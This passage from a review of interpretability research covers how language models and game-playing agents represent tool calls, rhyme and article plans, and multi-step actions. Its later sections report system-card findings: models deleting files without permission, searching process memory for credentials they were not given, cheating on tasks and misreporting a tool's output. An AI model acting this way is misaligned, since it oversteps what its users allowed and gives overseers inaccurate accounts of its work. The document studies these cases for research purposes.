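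*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives more reason for caution because it found that different tools relied on largely different internal features. The group had five Mistral and Llama models announce each step with a heading such as "Code" or "Search", and derived a separate vector for each tool. These vectors could also increase or decrease tool use. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector cut the average number of tool calls per math problem from 1.93 to 0.35. The two papers used different models, prompts and methods, so it remains unclear how much of the mechanism different tools share.

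### Which tool, and why

Gong and colleagues studied one binary choice on prompts they selected because the choice flipped cleanly. That selection makes perfect flip rates easier to achieve and leaves out borderline requests, where more of the model might affect the choice. Their circuit also doesn't explain whether the model needs a tool or which one it picks.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose among tools. They averaged the model's state over two or three example requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the model's state on a new request. Across eight models and a list of 15 tools, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs. It never worked for tools with nearly the same function, such as sending an email and sending a message.

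Wu and colleagues also patched every head and MLP block separately in two models. The five strongest heads accounted for 22% of the heads' summed effects in Gemma 3 4B, which has 272 heads, and less than 6% in Qwen 3 4B, which has 1,152. The choice of tool therefore looks more concentrated in Gemma, although individual effects don't simply add up when components interact. They stress that these components are not a complete circuit, so their counts can't be compared with the 1,075 components behind the decision to call a tool at all.

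Attention alone doesn't determine which tool a model chooses either. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) found that when models chose the wrong tool on a standard function-calling benchmark, they usually attended most to the correct one.

The model also seems to represent needing a tool partly separately from calling one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of problems and failed to make necessary ones on 3.5%. The researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) to predict whether a tool was needed and whether the model called one. In the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular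 directions. A vector that controls whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool may therefore contain little of the model's information about whether it needs one.

A model's internal states often contain information about whether it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to predict this need from the states of six models before they generated anything, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a successful probe doesn't show which components use the information. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) identified sparse features that predict tool need in GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, then set the most important ones to zero. This tested whether their probe relied on those features but left open whether the model's own decision does.

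## How many components carry a plan that the model never writes down?

A plan is harder to study than a decision to call a tool, because the decision shows up in the next token, while the plan concerns a word the model will write later. Most of the evidence comes from two small tasks: ending a line of verse with a rhyme, and choosing "a" or "an" before a noun. In one model, patching five attention heads together changes the rhyme about half the time. But larger models don't seem to use fewer components for their plans, and in the one family where researchers counted planning features, the larger models had more of them.

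### The rabbit and the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected Haiku to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then helped produce the word at the end of the line.

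To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team also suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem. Of the tokens they tried, this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The plan also affected the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which set up "like a starving rabbit".

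The team then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can write toward a word that researchers insert. It is weaker evidence of how often Haiku plans on its own, since the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed the features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tries to reproduce the result on open models, notes that the original work gives no figure for steering strength.

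### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen built a definition of latent planning on this experiment. A model plans if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a specific word or concept later than the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

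Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and removing an "Austin" representation at "Texas" prevents the answer. That satisfies the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whether or not it had worked out the city. (Some researchers use the term differently. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), latent planning means finding a path through several unwritten steps, which is a test of ability and doesn't count components.)

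The definition requires causal evidence, which a probe can't provide. A probe can predict a model's later words even if the model has no plan, because some text, such as the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, is predictable without one. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a probe on the state from which a model chooses "a" or "an". In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time, but this accuracy alone doesn't show that the model planned the word.

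Hanna and Ameisen used children's stories to demonstrate the problem. They gave models a first sentence and asked for a second that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the model's whole state at that token, in every layer, with the state from a story that had produced a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other story's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The model may have kept the relevant information at other tokens, but it evidently relied little on what the probe had found. The wording of the generated sentences wasn't specific to the animal either. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

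### An accountant

Hanna and Ameisen used a task in which an earlier word depends on a later one. The correct completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", so the model has to select "accountant" before it can choose the article. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects.

Every model did well when the correct article was "a", the more common one. But the two smallest always chose "a", the middle two got some of the "an" examples right, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of them. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the smaller models' failures. In a parallel task about animals leaving a group, even the smallest could work out how many remained, yet the smaller models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

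The researchers then looked for planning features, which they defined as features that were active just before the article and either promoted the planned word or responded strongly to it in other texts. In the accountant example, such features activated others that promote "an". To test them, the team made two changes:

- On examples the model got right, they set the planning features to zero. This made "an" less likely.
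- On examples the model got wrong, they multiplied the features' activations by five. This made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models.

Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a plan only to override it. Amplifying random features didn't help.

The researchers also tested whether an "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. They repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, to block indirect effects. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore work largely by activating other features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning.

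The planning features carry only a small share of the total influence in the attribution graph, probably because much of it runs through features that signal an upcoming article without favoring "a" or "an". The share was higher when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, even though about as many planning features were active. The number of active planning features therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on them.

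### Rhymes without much of a plan

The same Qwen3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs mostly showed it starting the second line with little sign of a plan, then looking up the rhyme sound near the end. Features that detect the approaching end of a line made it attend back to the first line to get that sound.

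To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the model also planned backward, the earlier words of the new second line should lead to the new rhyme more naturally than those of the original. To check this, the researchers removed the new line's last word and had the model fill it in, while still steering the model toward the new rhyme. Although the wording had changed, the model was no more likely to produce that rhyme than when it completed the original second line in the same way, so the changes did not prepare for the new ending.

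A few couplets showed signs of short-range planning. In one, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer models writing ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the words before the target word, for example by writing "had a recurring dream" when the target was "dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and prepared for it.

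### Five heads together, none alone

The late lookup in Qwen3 raises the question of where a model keeps the rhyme while it writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for this location in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that end in different words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the model's state at a chosen token from one line into the other (patching) and counted how often the rhyme changed to match the line the state came from.

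The table shows the results for four of the models when Ma and Rui replaced the state in all layers:

| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. Probes could still detect the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that position. The others continued to rely on the rhyme word itself.

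Patching one layer at a time showed that rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. Around layer 30 of 62, this reversed. Patching the line break had its strongest effect at layer 33, where replacing the whole state changed the rhyme 63% of the time.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and patched the top heads together. Patching up to three had almost no effect, even though each of the top three placed at least 95% of its attention on the last word. Patching five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, and patching more did not increase that rate.

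They also ran a stricter test, path patching, to isolate the route from the rhyme word through the heads to the line break. They changed only the rhyme word's state and saved the heads' resulting outputs at the line break, then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. Patching the same five heads this way changed the rhyme 57% of the time, 90% as often as replacing the whole state. With 15 heads, the rate fell to 32%. Patching random sets of heads or the MLP blocks at the line break had no effect.

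Testing components one at a time would have suggested that no head matters. One possible reason is that the heads' effects add up, while the test records only which rhyme wins. Suppose each of the five heads gives 1 point to the original rhyme, which gets another 2 points from elsewhere, and patching a head moves its point to the new rhyme. Patching one head leaves the original ahead 6 to 1, so no head can change the result alone. Patching three leaves the original ahead 4 to 3, and patching all five puts the new rhyme ahead 5 to 2. A score based on logits might have detected the smaller effects.

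These percentages come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples each. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The differences between 46%, 57% and 63% could therefore be mostly noise, but the jump from almost zero is harder to explain as noise because it is much larger.

The count of five heads also doesn't give the circuit's size, because the rest of the model ran normally. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so their test covers forward planning but doesn't show whether the model chose the words in between to lead to the new ending.

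### Do all models plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a very different conclusion about how common planning is. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning a universal mechanism. They steered each model by adding, at a single token, the difference between its average states for two rhyme sounds. They then used two main metrics:

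- **For forward planning**, they measured how often the second line ended with the new rhyme. In most models, this was close to how often the model rhymed correctly without steering.
- **For backward planning**, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, does it still choose "trick", which rhymed with the deleted line? All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, and steering changed which rhyme they returned to.

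They also measured how many of the model's predictions in the second line changed under steering, and how early the first change came. In a separate task, they steered models toward a different answer to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye". In all 23 models, this shifted the article from "an" to "a" before the noun appeared.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. Every model in the study responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with what Ma and Rui found in that model. In the other models, steering the last word may only change which word the model later attends to. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because it changes a later word predictably, but someone who requires the model to choose an ending in advance could reasonably call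 it memory.

Their test for backward planning is also more lenient than Hanna and Ameisen's. It removes only one word, so a model that selects "night" while writing "in the" would pass, even if it had no plan when the line began. It also deletes the first line, which makes small hints in the remaining words easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the strong steering toward the new rhyme, which could have hidden such hints. Both results fit models that plan a few words ahead but rarely a whole line.

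*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a specific later word and suppressing it changes the next token, removes the later word and changes at least one word between them. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

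But this test can miss plans. A model that has settled on a sound but not a word would fail it, and smaller models may plan sounds rather than words. Maar and colleagues could easily steer Gemma2 9B toward a rhyme sound, but when they tried to steer it between "light" and "night", the probability moved by at most 20 percentage points. In Gemma3 27B, it moved by up to 50. *Planning or Improvisation?* adds that the usual ways of finding features favor those that act just before a word appears. If steering with such features fails at the line break, a plan could still exist in features the search missed.

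Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

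### Two heads, fifty features or thousands

Studies that counted the parts of a plan got very different numbers because they counted different things. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B account for much of the effect of steering on the next word. In each of four couplets, they chose a point in the second line where steering had changed the next word. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of only those two heads with their outputs from the steered run. This recovered 59% to 93% of the change in logit difference. The heads carried information about the rhyme from the end of the first line, and MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 turned it into specific words. The two heads therefore transmit the plan, but the computation that uses it involves more components.

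Nainani and colleagues instead counted features, and they counted the same feature at two tokens twice. Their circuits for predicting one next token contained 20,000 to 30,000 features, even though they aimed to recover only 60% of the original prediction. Within each circuit, they grouped features in the same layer and at the same token that promoted the same later word, and these groups averaged about 50 features. Suppressing one group could remove a plan, but the model needed far more features to write the next token, just as tool calling takes many more parts to reproduce than to redirect.

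The same components do not seem to carry every plan. The two heads that Maar and colleagues found for rhymes contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question, where a different head seemed important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with common and easy ones. Models may still share components across tasks for narrower jobs, such as counting down to a required word, which is only one part of planning a sentence. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" and found attention heads that track the remaining length and are reused in other tasks.

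### What happens in larger models

In the article task, Hanna and Ameisen found more planning features in larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if scale concentrated plans in fewer components. On examples that required "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models had few active planning features. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly but far fewer when they failed, and the 14B model had many in both cases.

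Part of this trend could come from the method. Each layer has its own transcoder with 163,840 features, and the larger models have more layers, so there are more features to find. Comparing right and wrong answers within each of the 4B and 8B models gives better evidence, because the model and its transcoders stay the same. In both models, more planning features were active when planning succeeded.

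Gemma 3 models up to 12B relied on the last word of the first line to carry the plan, while the 27B model also used the line break. When Maar and colleagues prevented the 27B model from attending to either token, it could still rhyme and plan well. It failed only when they blocked both. The larger model has a backup, and a count based on one location would miss it. However, size alone doesn't explain the use of the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and doesn't use it, while Gemma 2 9B is smaller and does.

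None of these studies measured a full faithfulness curve for the same plan at several model sizes, so they can't show how the size of a complete planning circuit changes with scale. They also didn't follow a model through training, and came closest by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-2-2B's base version solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks, and in some of its failures it planned toward the wrong word. Nainani and colleagues had chosen only tasks that the tuned version solved, so the base version could not have outscored it. In Qwen3, the base models were slightly better than the tuned models at choosing "a" or "an", but much worse at choosing "is" or "are". These comparisons show how well a model plans before and after tuning, but not whether it uses fewer components.

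## Can acting over many steps be traced to a few components?

Calling a tool takes one token and finishing a rhyme takes one line, but an agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it responds to next. In small networks that learned a game purely from rewards, researchers have found the components that track a goal or hold a plan, though sometimes there are many. In a language model acting on live websites, researchers could predict a common mistake and often prevent it, but they couldn't trace it to particular components.

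### A maze with a piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. Each layer contains a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a channel corresponds to an area of the maze. Researchers can edit each channel separately, so a channel counts as a component.

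During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for the corner was a good way to find it. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split. Using three measures of distance, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

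Mini and colleagues then looked through the 128 channels at a point about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activity tracked the cheese's location. They tested these channels by replacing the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behavior mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

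Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a large positive value was often enough to send the agent toward the matching part of the maze. The researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct path to a target square. The average probability per step (a geometric mean) was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a 20-step path, editing all 11 would make the agent about four times as likely to follow the whole path as editing one. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

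Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The eleven channels are only the ones that researchers recognized by eye at one point in the network, so eleven is not the size of a circuit.

The team also made a "cheese vector" from the difference between the network's states with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Testing only addition or only subtraction could therefore make either vector look irrelevant.

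### A plan spread over most of a network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several studies use a type of network called DRC(3,3), which has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before each move. It learns from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how the game works.

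Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read such a network's plan. In all three layers, the probes could predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. To check whether the network uses this information, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to steer the agent along the long one. This succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent itself, and 56% to 81% of the time when they were for a box. Random vectors averaged 34% at best.

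Bush and colleagues also examined a checkpoint every million steps over the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how accurately probes could read the plan and how many more levels the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it extra time to compute. The two measures were strongly correlated, so the network seems to start benefiting from extra time at about the point when its plans form. But a plan can become easier to read whether it occupies more channels or fewer, so we can't infer from this whether the plan became more localized.

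In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 96 channels in another DRC(3,3) network hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. To test this classification, they erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

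The plan therefore takes up about 60% of the channels. Far fewer are enough to control the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues edited different groups of channels at 10,000 points in play and recorded how often this switched the agent to a different move that they were aiming for:

| What they edited | Channels | Moves switched |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
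| Planned box movements | 20 | 86.3% |
| Planned agent movements | 10 | 53.2% |

Four channels control the next move almost perfectly, but they contain no information about later moves. As with tool calling, changing a decision takes far fewer components than producing it. The score for agent movements is low partly because those channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the network through probes was less effective, scoring 82.5% for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because the probes also relied on channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it.

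Although the plan is spread over so many channels, the researchers could explain much of how the network builds it:

1. Connections from the image of the board activate plan channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other connections extend these path segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
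4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes left two equally good routes active at once, as this account predicts. With the path-extending connections made 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, also had the path-extending connections and the competition between directions. A mechanism can evidently be understandable without being small, in this case because many channels repeat the same few operations.

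Both games give researchers advantages that they lack with language agents. The channels line up with the board, so researchers can read them like maps. They can also build two levels that differ in only one respect, rerun them repeatedly, and judge a whole game by whether the agent solved it. Because they know the exact reward, they can see where the network departs from it. In Sokoban, every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan channels don't represent path length. The network still tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

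### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a much messier case in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received the task, a summary of the page, its most recent steps, and a list of available actions. It took 2,071 actions over 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them named page elements that weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't available instead of clicking the "Shop" link.

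In such cases, the model's state in the late layers corresponded to generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to have chosen an action that would work on a typical website, whether or not this one offered it. A linear probe predicted these errors from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 (0.5 is chance).

To find the components responsible, the researchers started from valid actions and disrupted one component at a time, either by amplifying an MLP block tenfold or by adding noise to an attention head. Disrupting most components had little effect. When a disruption did cause an error, it usually produced a garbled name, unlike the natural errors, which named plausible but nonexistent search boxes.

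They then tried to fix the errors by amplifying groups of heads and weakening groups of MLP blocks, which had reduced another kind of hallucination in earlier work. They also tried steering, by adding the probe's vector at the point where the model starts to identify a page element:

| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple all heads in layer 22, halve MLP blocks in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
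| Triple the ten heads with the largest effects, halve three MLP blocks | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steer at layer 17 | 85% | 7% |
| Steer at layer 17, with the action list in a new format | 58% | 7% |

Valid actions are about twice as common as errors, so the last column matters more than it may seem. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the best component intervention would lower the error rate only from 32.6% to about 31%, while steering would lower it to about 10%. The 31% estimate is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of more than 40 combinations. The steering test was small, with only 41 errors judging by the percentages.

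Steering works much better than changing components, but it doesn't explain the errors. The vector also depends on details unrelated to whether a button exists. Steering fixed 85% of errors when the action list was in JSON, but 58% when it was a numbered list. The probe could predict errors at the end of the prompt, but steering there fixed at most 42%. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated errors from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

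### Why the usual circuit methods fail here

Aghzal and colleagues argue that circuit methods rely on two assumptions that don't hold for agents. The first is localizability, meaning that a small set of components and input positions within one step accounts for the behavior, and that this set stays the same from case to case. The failed component interventions are evidence against localizability, but they aren't conclusive, because a circuit could be responsible for an error even if strengthening or weakening parts of it doesn't correct the error. The researchers didn't measure a faithfulness curve, so their results don't show how large the circuit is.

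The evidence about input positions is more convincing. In cases where the model wrongly began with "Search", the team added noise to different parts of the prompt. Corrupting the action list had by far the largest effect, reducing the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the task description. But this doesn't show which property of the list led to the error. In factual recall, by contrast, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, so it is clear what the model relied on.

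The input that determines the model's choice also varies between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element earlier in the episode. Corrupting the action list usually didn't change the choice in those steps, because the model could recover the element from its record of past actions. In the other half, the list was the model's only source for the element. A circuit search that averages over these steps would probably combine two mechanisms, as happened when mixing addition with a memory task produced a single circuit for both.

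The second assumption is stationarity, meaning that the conditions for the model's decisions stay comparable from step to step. Activation patching needs matched runs, but a web agent's runs soon stop matching because every action changes the page and adds to the history. Aghzal and colleagues showed this by taking steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removing that action from the list, and running the model again. The model invented an element only 38% of the time and otherwise chose something else from the list. By the next step, the original and altered runs picked the same element only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical.

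However, stationarity breaks down only after the first altered action. When the action disappears from the list, the two runs still have the same page and history, so the 38% of cases in which the model then made an error could serve as matched pairs. This would be a selected sample, but the prompt pairs for tool calling were also selected.

### Measuring a circuit over an episode

Researchers could adapt circuit methods to agents in several ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is to freeze an episode at a decision point, save everything the model has received so far, change one item, and compare only the next action. This restores a matched pair for that step. Gong and colleagues tested their tool-call vector this way in customer service conversations.

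Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related experiment on real coding sessions. The researchers found transcripts in which a model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before that action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue it, with and without steering. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for negative emotions or for traits such as "cautious" made them less likely, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting.

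Analyzing a single frozen step leaves out the earlier steps that led to the decision. If a model settled on a bad approach three steps earlier, the saved transcript already contains that approach, and a circuit found at the frozen step may explain only how the model continues it. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in an experiment where the pretrained model continued transcripts that ended just before a bad action. Its researchers couldn't rule out that the model was picking up on subtle signs of misbehavior already in the text.

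Researchers could also patch across positions, matching them by role instead of by their place in the text. For a web agent, they could replace the model's state at every mention of the chosen button, in both the action list and the history. This would handle cases where the model falls back on its history. But each extra position also brings in results already computed in the other run, which is the same drawback as restoring a circuit's clean values. Researchers also have to decide in advance which positions correspond, and two different web pages may have no good match.

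A third option is to score whole sequences of actions. For a recorded episode, the score could be

log P(episode) = log P(action 1 | history 1) + … + log P(action T | history T),

where each history is the one from the recording. Researchers could then calculate faithfulness from this score in the usual way. This keeps the inputs fixed, but it ignores how the agent would respond to the consequences of its own mistakes. The alternative is to let the agent continue with some components disabled and check whether it still succeeds, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban. On a live website, the page may have changed by the second attempt, and the agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with the disabled components.

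Scoring whole episodes is a much stricter test than scoring single steps. If a circuit picks the same action as the full model 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would match a whole 20-step sequence only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Different steps may also depend on different components. A circuit for the whole episode has to include all of them, so it could be much larger than the circuit for any single step.

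### An attribution graph of a misreported result

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, contain some of the few attempts to trace agentic behavior in frontier models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used an attribution graph to investigate why the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one episode, the answer to a math problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers asked whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

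The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. The other attended to the user's question, where the model had worked out an answer before calling the tool and a feature for "ends in 91" was active. The second mechanism determined the number the model reported. Anthropic concluded that the model had reused its earlier answer and that the false report didn't come from an intention to deceive. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong number, which suggests that the model then represented its report as false.

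This example shows that it can be hard to guess which input is responsible for an answer. A researcher who patched only the tool's result would have missed the source. But the system card shows the graph as a simplified diagram, without the number of nodes or edges or the share of influence they hold, so readers can't tell from it how sparse the computation was. The graph also covers only one output in one episode.

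The analysis of Mythos Preview used individual features and steering instead of attribution graphs, and it too gives no component count for a behavior. It does show that a single feature can be misleading. In one session, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse to continue, although one might expect it to search more. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model internally represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it carries them out.

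The researchers also compared Mythos Preview before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions became more common, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. They had trouble tracing these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature often affected behavior differently at different points in post-training. Counting the active features at each checkpoint would miss these changes in a feature's effect.

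## Do circuits shrink during pretraining or in larger models?

Circuits sometimes shrink, but not as a rule. In the first large study, the number of components in a circuit fluctuated during pretraining without a clear pattern, and larger models tended to need more of them. A later study counted neurons and found that the number used for one grammatical skill dropped steeply, mostly after the models had already mastered it. All the tasks in this research are far simpler than agentic tasks.

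### The Pythia study

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn: IOI, subject-verb agreement, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier.

At each checkpoint, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used binary search to look for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance. The search began with a range from one edge to 5% of the model's edges and repeatedly halved it. This is fast, but it can miss the smallest circuit if faithfulness dips as edges are added, and faithfulness dipped this way in Elimadi's GPT-2 models. To compare sizes, they counted the attention heads and MLP blocks in each circuit.

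Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn any sooner. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning IOI or just before.

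Individual heads then changed roles while task performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "11" into "12", lost that role late in training just as another head gained it.

To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers tested the three steps of the IOI mechanism at successive checkpoints. For example, they measured how much of the total influence on the name movers came from S-inhibition heads, whichever heads filled that role at the time. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. This is fairly strong evidence that the algorithm stayed the same even when different heads carried it out, although it covers only one of the four tasks.

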